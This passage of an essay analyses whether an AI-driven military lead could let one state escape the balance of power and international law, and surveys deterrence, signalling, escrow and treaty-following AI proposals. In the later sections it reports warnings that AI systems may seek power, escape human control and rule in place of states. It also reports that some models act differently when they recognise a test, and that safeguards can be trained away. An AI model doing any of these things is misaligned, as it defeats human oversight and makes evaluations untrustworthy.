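According to Patell and Guest, a state can gain a decisive strategic advantage only if it reduces the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it could bear. They cite several sceptics who think this would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Katzke and Futerman (2024) add in *The Manhattan Trap* that AI would have to produce a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement through their own programmes.

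Two of the sceptics, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a state could escape retaliation in three ways. It could destroy the rival's whole arsenal in a first strike, disable the networks the rival's leaders use to order a launch, or build defences that stop the missiles in flight.

A first strike is difficult because it has to destroy every target. Suppose a rival has six missile submarines at sea and a hundred missile trucks on its roads, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

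| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all six submarines | Chance of destroying all 100 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 94% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so one surviving submarine may be enough to ruin the attacker's victory. In practice, the chances of destroying each submarine would not be independent, because a method that finds one may find them all, and a hidden flaw in the attacker's software might make the entire strike fail. Rodriguez, the interviewer, reports the guests' view that even a 95 per cent effective first strike would leave the stakes unchanged.

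The attacker also could not know which row of the table applied to it. The American political scientist James Fearon argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that even a very intelligent machine would have no sound basis for estimating the odds of a successful disarming strike. The strike would combine thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty.

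### Countermeasures and the time they take

Fearon concludes that even AI far beyond human ability will not undo what he calls the nuclear revolution, because a threatened state could respond in so many ways. It could build decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or choose its plans by tossing coins, which no intelligence could predict. If AI made missile submarines easy to find at sea, Russia could move its submarines into Lake Baikal and the United States could move its own into Lake Superior. If missile defence became perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

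Fearon's main example of what a modest arsenal can do is North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with that of the United States but whose nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conflicts between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, which go to the side willing to run the greater risk. A state fighting for its survival will usually accept more risk than one that merely wants to get its way.

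Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wrote that the advantage from a lead in AI would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", partly because robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Pimpale (2026) gives a more detailed forecast in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but far too expensive. For example, if a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender goes bankrupt first. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold for the leader but not for its rivals. The leader could then afford radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

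Judging by Pimpale's own figures, this would be difficult. A tenfold saving would only bring the price of his interceptor down to that of the missile. His example of a reversed ratio assumes a hundredfold saving, to $100,000 per interceptor. The two American rocket companies whose accounts he examines spend between 31 and 51 per cent of their money on production and the rest on research and administration. If AI cut only research and administration, to a tenth of their current cost, the total would fall by a factor of roughly two to three. A tenfold fall requires production to become much cheaper too. Pimpale expects that it will, because the price of many components reflects design and testing more than materials. For example, an instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

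The speed of technical progress is a better reason to worry than cost. Construction of the first American Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. A paper from OpenAI describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate, while some of the new submarines would not yet have gone to sea.

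The attacker would also have to build a fleet of satellites and interceptors, which would take years to launch, in full view of the states it threatened. Those states could respond with decoys and smuggled devices, which need neither advanced AI nor large factories. A large nuclear power with a few years' warning could therefore probably keep its deterrent, but a small one might not. Britain, for example, keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and may have only one submarine on patrol, so an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of finding it would have the same chance of disarming Britain at sea.

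The countermeasures are also dangerous. Fearon accepts that states may respond with an arms race and riskier ways of controlling their weapons. According to Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the United States, China and Russia are already upgrading their arsenals to close gaps they perceive in their deterrents.

### Who leads in late 2026

The United States has a small lead over China in AI. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index (quoted in Business Today, 2026) says instead that the gap has "effectively closed" and that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025. The index put the American lead at 2.7 per cent in March 2026.

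These findings conflict less than they seem to, because one measures the gap in time and the other in performance. A difference of 3 per cent can represent months of work if scores are rising slowly. The trend is also uncertain. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China was closing the gap, and in October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent, "the lowest on record". By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

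The gap between the United States and China is much larger in computing power than in model quality. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips and China had 15 per cent. With five times the capacity, the United States could run about five times as many copies of an equally good model. If AI agents become a kind of workforce, the number of copies may matter more than a few months' difference in quality.

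Other states can obtain capable models without developing them. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. States still need chips and electricity to run these models. Segal doubts that middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union could ever catch up if AI began to improve itself rapidly.

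Cyber operations may give the leader an advantage sooner than new weapons would, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Pimpale notes that Anthropic's Mythos model has shown that AI can discover security flaws. He thinks anyone is unlikely to be able to hack a nuclear early-warning system outright, but that such flaws could help an attacker confuse or delay it. Fearon observes that a state will also be less confident that it can carry out a complex attack if it fears hidden intruders in its own systems.

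An American lead is also not quite a lead for the American government, because private companies develop the best models. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal says a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply chain risk while the company's Claude model was supporting American operations in Iran. By contrast, he says the Communist Party is clearly in command in China.

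### What foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (July 2026) reports a survey of more than 350 people with knowledge of AI, security, law or related fields. Respondents predicted, on scales from 0 to 100, how concentrated the ability to build frontier AI would be in 2035 and how coherent its governance would be.

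The respondents disagreed sharply about how many actors would be able to build frontier models. About 46 per cent expected only two or three, while 54 per cent expected dozens of states and other actors. Only 10 per cent chose a score between 40 and 60 on this question. The respondents agreed much more about governance, and more than 80 per cent scored its coherence below 50. The mean score was 32 and the median was 29.

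The survey had no question about whether one state would become dominant. Two or three actors would preserve a balance of power if they were rival great powers that check one another, but might destroy it if they were all American companies. The respondents also predicted the spread of a technology, not its military effect. If Fearon is right, even a monopoly on frontier AI would not make a state dominant.

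The answers on governance are more troubling for the view that a balance of power produces law by itself. Over half the respondents thought frontier AI would spread widely, but most doubted that coherent rules would follow. More than 70 per cent thought a binding treaty or a serious accident would make governance more coherent.

### Coalitions against a leader that grows quickly

AI could quickly make the leader stronger than any coalition. Suppose the leader starts with 30 per cent of all power, AI increases its power by half every year, and everyone else's power grows by 5 per cent a year. After about five months, the leader is stronger than a coalition with half of the others' power. In less than two and a half years, it is stronger than all of them combined. Governments have often taken longer than that to agree on which state is a threat.

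These growth rates are only an illustration, and ordinary military power grows far more slowly because it depends on factories, training and organisation. Fearon stresses that there will almost always be a delay between an AI's idea for a weapon and an army's ability to use it. He also guesses that AI will favour the defender, since attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them. If so, a weaker coalition might still hold its own territory.

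Rivals might act before the leader grows too strong. Hendrycks and colleagues think states would use cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb data centres to sabotage any AI project that threatened to give one state a strategic monopoly. They believe the threat of sabotage already deters such projects. This would be a new kind of counterweight, since one state with good hackers might provide it alone.

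Pimpale points out that sabotage works only early, before the leader has trained the AI that matters. But the evidence of danger is weakest then. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. They add that either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

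Bombing a state to stop it from gaining a decisive lead in AI would preserve the balance of power by breaking the law, as Britain did when it seized the Danish fleet in 1807. The United Nations Charter forbids preventive bombing, and no general rule of international law prohibits training a model.

Even if Fearon is right about nuclear-armed states, the counterweight might disappear for states without nuclear weapons. He accepts that AI could help its first users take territory from a non-nuclear opponent, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. A leading state with subnuclear dominance would have to respect the borders of Russia or China, but might not have to respect those of Brazil or Indonesia unless a nuclear power was willing to risk its own cities to defend them. The law against conquest would then protect some states much better than others, as the equality claim predicts.

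### What other states could still withhold

AI could also reduce what the leader would lose if others stopped cooperating with it, even without any change in military power. Suppose the leader would lose 4 a year if other states cut off trade: 3 for services and manufactured goods, and 1 for raw materials and specialised equipment. If AI and robots replace those services and manufactured goods, the yearly loss falls to 1. With the discount factor used earlier, the total loss falls from 36 to 9, so a breach worth 10 becomes profitable.

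Software, accounting and design would probably be the easiest imports to replace, so states that export them, such as India, would lose much of their leverage. Exporters of copper or lithium might gain some, because building many robots and data centres takes a great deal of metal, which AI cannot generate as it can software.

The American AI industry depends heavily on foreign suppliers. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced of them. While this lasts, the United States cannot build its lead alone, and a few small states can withhold things it badly needs. Hendrycks and colleagues urge the United States to make more chips at home. That would protect its supply in a war over Taiwan, but it would also remove one of its strongest reasons to consider other states' wishes.

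Other states might also come to depend on the leader more than it depends on them. If hospitals, banks and armies around the world relied on the leader's AI, other states would have much to lose by retaliating when it broke international law. Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation. The leader could then use outcasting against other states, including to enforce rules that it did not keep itself.

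Whether the leader became dominant would depend partly on how complete these changes were. Norland needed both its new ships and its own grain. Other states could still put pressure on a state that had unbeatable weapons but imported its chips, at least until it seized the factories or learned to do without them.

### Consent and legitimacy

A leading state that could produce what it wanted at home and defend itself alone would have fewer reasons to bargain over treaties, and might announce its terms instead. Existing treaties would still bind it, but new rules, including any on AI, would increasingly reflect what it was willing to accept.

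AI might affect custom even more, because the leader could be the only state with any practice in a new field. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, governments did not object to the satellite passing above their territory, and states soon accepted free passage in space as law. If only one state had swarms of underwater drones or interceptors in orbit, it could try to establish rules for them in the same way. Its companies might set rules before it does. Segal expects them to be able to set technical and safety standards that limit what governments at home and abroad can later require.

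The wish for legitimacy restrains a strong state largely because unwilling subjects are expensive to control. According to Krisch, empires often avoided direct rule for the same reason. If AI systems could do the work of officials and soldiers, conquered territory would cost less to hold. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI surveillance could create an "unshakable totalitarian regime". A dominant state with such tools might annex countries that Rome would have left as allies. Annexation is the most plausible way for AI to make the existence claim true.

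Control might not become so easy. Fearon considers it fanciful that AI could make large majorities believe whatever its owner wanted, and expects propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead. Even a state that could watch everyone might prefer willing partners, particularly for work that depends on trust.

The last restraint on a dominant state would be its own institutions, and AI could weaken those too. Katzke and Futerman argue that a government or company in control of superintelligence would gain unprecedented power over citizens, probably more than democratic checks could contain. Officials and soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but an AI workforce loyal to one leader might obey it. For now, rivalry between AI companies and the American government keeps some of this power divided.

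### A temporary lead

A lead that others expect to end would leave much of the counterweight in place. The United States was the only state with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had few bombs and the Soviet army was close to Western Europe, so the monopoly did not amount to dominance. According to Winter-Levy, the United States was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, but it was never confident enough that it could destroy the whole Soviet arsenal to find a first strike attractive.

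An AI lead could be short-lived. Rendall and colleagues cite the view that espionage would soon spread the leader's secrets, since thieves can copy a trained model much more easily than a shipyard. Open-weight models already spread similar abilities within months. Rivals might also find strengths that AI does not provide. A leader that expected them to catch up would have reason to keep rules that would protect it later.

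The danger is that the leading state might use a temporary lead to secure a permanent one. It could do this without conquering anyone if it stopped the other serious AI programmes, perhaps by sabotage or by threatening to cut off their chips. Aschenbrenner hoped that the United States would then offer its rivals a bargain that included a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume China would let the United States get so far ahead without starting a preventive war. China would also have to believe the promise, even though the United States would soon be free to break it.

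Whether a lead is long enough therefore depends on what the leader can do during it. A state might be able to break into many foreign networks in seven months, but it is very unlikely to be able to build a missile shield in that time. A lead of several years, together with factories that could build more factories, would be much closer to what Oppenheim feared. No state has such a lead in late 2026.

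### If the state does not control its AI

Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could turn the present anarchy among states into a hierarchy with itself at the top. They add that if the AI escaped human control, it might "itself become the hierarch".

They worry that nobody can yet be sure what goals an AI has learned in training. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so a very capable system might seek power even if nobody intended it to. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also warn that a race between states makes this outcome more likely, because each state has reason to spend less time on safety. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI that acts for itself, so his argument that nuclear deterrence is durable does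 not address this danger.

None of the mechanisms that might restrain a dominant state would clearly work on such an AI. It would have no voters, no need for foreign recognition and perhaps no use for trade. The state that won the race would be no more able to check it than the states that lost. Governments might keep following rules among themselves, as Greek cities did under Rome, but only where those rules did not obstruct the AI.

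## Binding a state before it becomes dominant

Suppose Norland has not yet launched its new ships. Its five neighbours still have fifty warships to its forty, and they could burn the new ones in the shipyard. Norland promises to keep respecting their borders if they leave the shipyard alone. The neighbours may believe that Norland means this today, but once the new ships are at sea, nobody will be able to make it keep its promise.

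Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A state makes a promise while others can still punish it for breaking its word, and the promise has to hold after they no longer can. A treaty does not solve the problem, because it is also a promise. If the neighbours expect Norland to break its promise, they have a reason to attack now, even though everyone would be better off if Norland kept it and nobody fought.

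Patell and Guest examine the version of this problem that the United States would face if AI put it on course for a decisive strategic advantage. They define "trampling" as using such an advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as a strategy of not trampling rivals and convincing them in advance that they won't be trampled. Their main aim is to prevent a war that would be ruinous for the United States even if it won.

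A dominant United States could keep this narrow promise of restraint and still ignore every trade ruling it lost. Other states would survive and could keep making law with one another, which would guard against the outcome most likely to make the existence claim true. The promise would do little to weaken the effectiveness claim, since the United States would have agreed to obey only the most basic rule.

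### Why present conduct proves little

Patell and Guest describe two obstacles to a believable promise. The power shift problem is that evidence from today may not apply once the state is far stronger. The United States now keeps many promises because it needs other states, so a rival can learn little from this about how it would act if it no longer needed them. Penalties would also deter less. A loss of $1 trillion would hurt today, but it might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied many times.

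The type shift problem is that a state's intentions can change, a worry Fénelon also had about kings. Governments lose office, and officials who have never held overwhelming power may want different things once they have it. A rival could be sure that the present American government is sincere and still fear the next one.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A state can try to overcome these doubts with a costly signal, an action expensive enough to reveal its intentions or change its incentives. Patell and Guest use a classification by the political scientist Quek, which depends on when the state pays and whether its later conduct affects the bill:

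- When a state ties its hands, it pays only if it breaks its promise. A public pledge does this by putting its reputation at risk.
- It pays a sunk cost at once, whatever it does later, as when it mobilises troops.
- It pays installment costs later, again whatever it does. The upkeep of a military base abroad is an example.
- It pays a reducible cost at once but can recover the money through its later conduct. A deposit that it gets back for keeping its promise would work this way.

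Patell and Guest test these signals in a simple game in their appendices. State A may be restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. It chooses a signal, and State B then decides whether to start a preventive war. If B does not, A gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to trample B. War harms both states, but B would rather fight than lose its independence. A gains an amount *V* from trampling B if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained.

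To illustrate what an aggressive state would end up with once it had its advantage, suppose that *V* is 100 and the signal reduces its payoff by 120.

| Kind of signal | Result if it tramples B | Result if it refrains | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | −20 | 0 | Refrains |
| Sunk cost | −20 | −120 | Tramples B |
| Installment cost | −20 | −120 | Tramples B |
| Reducible cost | −20 | 0 | Refrains |

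Sunk and installment costs cannot change A's final choice, because A bears them whatever it chooses. They do not reveal A's intentions either. If a war would cost A 50, a restrained A would accept up to 50 in such costs to avoid it. An aggressive A would accept up to 150, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to gain 100. Any cost high enough to deter an aggressive A would therefore deter a restrained one too.

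Tying hands and reducible costs work if the penalty, *m*, is at least as large as the gain, *V*. An aggressive state would then send the signal to avoid a war, and afterwards keep its promise because it would gain nothing by breaking it. B would be safe without learning whether the other state was aggressive. B can tell this from the signal only in the special case where an aggressive state would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that others will catch up.

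The penalty is hard to collect from a state that nobody can check. A dominant state may care little about its reputation abroad. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain from it. They expect some backlash, since Americans might prefer outgrowing their rivals to ruling them as tyrants, but probably not enough to make a pledge credible by itself. A deposit does not depend on opinion at home or abroad, but it has to be held where the dominant state cannot take it back.

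Type shift adds a further condition. Let *p* be the probability that a restrained A turns aggressive and tramples B, *V*ᴮ what B would then lose, and *c* what B would lose by going to war. B refrains from war only if *pV*ᴮ ≤ *c*, or *p* ≤ *c*/*V*ᴮ. If B would lose a tenth as much from a war as from losing its independence, it will tolerate at most a one-in-ten chance of being trampled. This condition, which predicts when a state will strike first, resembles the "compound ratio" of the probability and size of an evil that Vattel used to judge when a state may do so.

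The condition matters most when the penalty is smaller than the gain. A penalty large enough to restrain an aggressive state would also restrain one that became aggressive later, unless its new leaders valued dominance more than anyone had expected.

### Removing the option of attack

A foreclosure guarantee, as Patell and Guest call it, would make trampling very difficult or impossible, whereas a penalty only discourages it. For example, the United States might build AI systems that lack certain abilities, such as designing superweapons, or systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them.

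Rivals would have to believe that the American systems they know about are harmless and that no others exist. To rule out secret systems, inspectors might need to track a large share of the computing power in the United States. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an overview of inspection methods, advises readers to imagine the most advanced states trying to get around each one. A state close to dominance would be especially hard to inspect, since its AI might find tricks that the inspectors' weaker AI would miss.

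Harmless AI could also help design dangerous things, such as better rockets or sensors, that the army could later use without its help. And a system that refused to attack other countries might still help build a successor that did not refuse. Each generation could insist that the next inherit the same guarantee, but Patell and Guest warn that this would make the AI's goals very hard to change. That is dangerous if the goals turn out to be wrong.

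Patell and Guest acknowledge that a guarantee that overcame all this would raise a question of definition. If American chips verifiably prevented the government from turning AI into weapons, we could say either that it had a decisive advantage but was restrained, or that it had never gained the advantage. The second description seems more accurate, and it fits Oppenheim's thesis well, because it suggests that the surest way to bind a state may be to keep it from becoming omnipotent.

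### Proposals for the United States

The easiest proposal to carry out is for AI developers to write respect for other states' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how their systems should behave, and to train the systems to follow it. The United States has already pledged to respect other states' sovereignty, for example in the UN Charter. The government could add a public procedure for changing the specifications, audits whenever anyone removed the rule, and strict limits on access to versions of the systems without it.

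These steps would make a violation slower and more visible but would not prevent one. Users can often get AI systems to do what the developers have forbidden, and anyone who holds a copy of a model can cheaply train it to stop refusing.

Limits built into hardware might be harder to remove. Some researchers propose "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms on chips that would restrict what AI systems running on them can do. In 2025 the designers thought the technology might need several more years. As with other foreclosure guarantees, permitted research could still produce weapons.

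Patell and Guest would also use the division of power inside the United States. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who starts limited hostilities without approval from Congress must report them within 48 hours and end them within 60 days. Presidents have interpreted this law narrowly. In 2011, for example, the government argued that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities". Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, which would give opponents a chance to object and make breaking a promise more politically damaging.

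Such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill applied only to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end within a day. Presidents can also limit notice of some covert operations to eight members of Congress. Even a well-drafted law would depend on Congress to use it, and the Senate's failure in January 2026 to restrict further force against Venezuela is a poor sign.

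The United States could create a reducible cost through escrow, by depositing something valuable with an independent party and forfeiting it if it trampled a rival. Money is a poor choice, because the United States could wait for its refund and attack the next day. Patell and Guest suggest AI chips instead. The chips would sit in a country that Washington had little control over, and Americans could use them remotely for as long as they liked. If the United States broke its commitment, the host country could seize or destroy them.

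This arrangement would deliberately recreate the kind of dependence Norland had on its neighbours' grain. But the deposit would have to grow with the American economy for its loss to remain painful, and a dominant state might take the chips back by force. The host could reduce that risk by destroying the chips at the first sign of an attack, so that the United States would have to strike the host and the victim at the same time. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such a limit on its sovereignty today.

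They also consider automatic penalties, such as a switch that would cut the power to military data centres after an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran set a partial precedent. After a complaint of serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so no permanent member could protect Iran with its veto. An automatic switch would be riskier than a diplomatic procedure, because an enemy might trigger it by deception and disable American defences.

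### AI agents that follow treaties

A government's promise would need no outside enforcer if its own staff refused to break it. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose building that refusal into AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents would follow their state's instructions unless doing so would violate a designated treaty. Cullen O'Keefe and others had earlier proposed agents that obey domestic law, and Maas and Olasunkanmi extend that plan to treaties.

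Before acting, such an agent would look for treaty provisions that the action might breach and consider their plausible interpretations. If the text was unclear, it might consult the rulings of a court or arbitral body named in the treaty. It would then estimate the risk of a breach and refuse to act if that risk was too high.

Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that ordinary AI agents would remove an existing restraint. An official whose superior tells him to break a treaty may object on moral grounds, leak the order to a newspaper, or worry about prosecution. An AI agent that follows orders regardless of the law would do none of these things. They cite experiments in which people asked humans or machines to cheat for them, and the machines complied much more often. Foreign governments would also struggle to tell whether an agent had broken a treaty on orders or on its own initiative, and might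 assume the worst.

If AI agents that follow treaties did most of a government's work, they could restrain it even when no foreign state could. That would be a serious answer to Oppenheim, who looked to the power of other states for enforcement. But *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on AI agents and the law, identifies a technical gap in the proposal, which assumes that an AI can "reflect" on legal issues and decide to refuse.

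Maas and Olasunkanmi report evidence for this doubt. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that language models could explain how to identify a rule of customary law and give plausible answers about particular rules. But when they asked how the models had reached those answers, they learned that the models had relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit organisations. An agent's stated reasons may therefore not be its real ones. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that governments could test agents until they agreed on the results, much as we judge human judges by the consistency of their decisions because we cannot read their minds. But test results can be misleading, because some AI systems change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

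More capable AI would not settle the political objections. Each state would probably want its AI agents to favour interpretations that suited it, as government lawyers often do. A state might also post large amounts of false evidence online about how governments apply a treaty, to mislead other states' agents.

The most serious difficulty is that a dominant state could replace its treaty-following agents with ones that obey it. It could also withdraw from the treaty, as the United States has often done after unwelcome rulings. Maas and Olasunkanmi leave open how their treaties should deal with withdrawal. The agents would then restrain the state only if officials, judges or voters at home insisted on keeping them.

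### How uncertainty helps

All these measures look weak if a rival is certain that the United States will become dominant and wants to trample it. Patell and Guest point out that real governments are much less certain, which makes restraint easier to show.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival sees a 30 per cent chance that a decisive AI lead is possible. If it is possible, the rival sees a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get it, and if so, a 20 per cent chance that the United States will destroy the rival's independence. The rival's total risk of losing its independence this way is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 3 per cent. If American restraint measures cut the 20 per cent chance to 10 per cent, the total risk falls to 1.5 per cent.

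Whether that is enough depends on what the rival would lose by acting first. Suppose that sabotage would certainly stop the American project and would harm the rival 2 per cent as much as losing its independence would. By the condition *p* ≤ *c*/*V*ᴮ, the rival will tolerate a risk of up to 2 per cent of losing its independence, so it sabotages the project when the risk is 3 per cent and waits when it is 1.5 per cent.

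The United States only has to reduce the rival's fear of being trampled from 20 per cent to about 13 per cent to bring the total below 2 per cent. If the rival were certain that a decisive American lead was coming, that fear would have to fall to 2 per cent, which imperfect measures are unlikely to achieve. A rival may also expect the lead to be temporary, in which case the promise has to last only until others catch up.

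Uncertainty may not last either. If the United States pulls ahead, the rival might raise its first two estimates to 60 and 90 per cent. Even if it put the chance of being trampled at 10 per cent, the total risk would be 5.4 per cent, and the rival would attack. As the danger grows, restraint becomes harder to show.

Some measures could even cause alarm. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret AI weapons might lead states to think such weapons are close. If the rules halved the fear of trampling but doubled the rival's estimate of the probability that a decisive lead is possible, the total risk would remain at 3 per cent.

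### Preserving a balance by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt to AI development would last. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged", they write. They would rather rely on the threat of sabotage to keep any state from gaining a strategic monopoly. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

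A state that feared a rival's AI project would begin by spying on it. It might then secretly corrupt the training data so that the finished model performed poorly, or openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling and power systems. Missile strikes on data centres would come later, and wider hostilities last. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could not reliably protect its project. Underground data centres could take three to five times as long to build, and hackers or disloyal employees could still damage them.

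Hendrycks and colleagues think that to maintain the standoff, governments would have to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, and build large data centres away from cities. Governments should also agree not to fortify these centres, much as the superpowers limited their missile defences in 1972. Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. An AI inspector might protect a site's secrets by reporting only whether the site complied. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the standoff would eventually give way to slow, jointly supervised development with shared benefits.

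The plan closely resembles Oppenheim's prescription, since both rely on force to keep any state from becoming omnipotent. But the League he supported in 1918 would have acted only against a state that had already resorted to arms, whereas saboteurs would have to act before the leading state had attacked anyone. For that reason, much of what the plan threatens is illegal.

It would also protect less than Oppenheim hoped. Sabotage might keep the United States and China from dominating each other, but it would give neither a reason to defend a small country's trading rights, and it would not stop either from conquering a weak neighbour with ordinary weapons.

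Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the standoff requires rational leaders who understand one another's threats. A government might mistake a commercial data centre for a bid for dominance, or blame the wrong country for a fault in its own training run. Katzke and Futerman add that having limited attacks available could make war more likely. A state that would never start a nuclear war might try a cyberattack or a conventional strike because it wrongly expected the fighting to stay limited.

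Katzke and Futerman would preserve the balance by agreement. They argue that states face a trust dilemma in which each prefers that nobody build superintelligence but will race if it expects the others to. Suppose two states each score 4 if both abstain and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone scores 3 and one that abstains alone scores 0. If *q* is the chance that the other state abstains, abstaining scores 4*q* on average and racing scores 2 + *q*, so abstaining is better whenever *q* is above two-thirds. In this example, inspectors would only have to make each state more than two-thirds confident that the other is abstaining.

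The argument depends on the scores. If a state valued winning the race at 5, it would race even if it were sure the other would abstain, and better inspections alone would not help. Hendrycks and colleagues think armed forces want the abilities that such an agreement would forbid. Katzke and Futerman reply that winning is worth much less than it seems, because a race risks war, loss of control over the AI, and the end of democracy at home. They also expect that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, but that is doubtful while companies develop the most capable models for ordinary customers.

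Threats and promises could support each other. The threat of sabotage would give a leading state a reason to accept inspections or put chips in escrow while others could still stop it, and those measures would give its rivals less reason to carry out the threat. But rivals with that much leverage might demand more than their own independence. Patell and Guest worry that once the United States could make binding promises about AI, its adversaries might try to coerce it into promises it ought to refuse.
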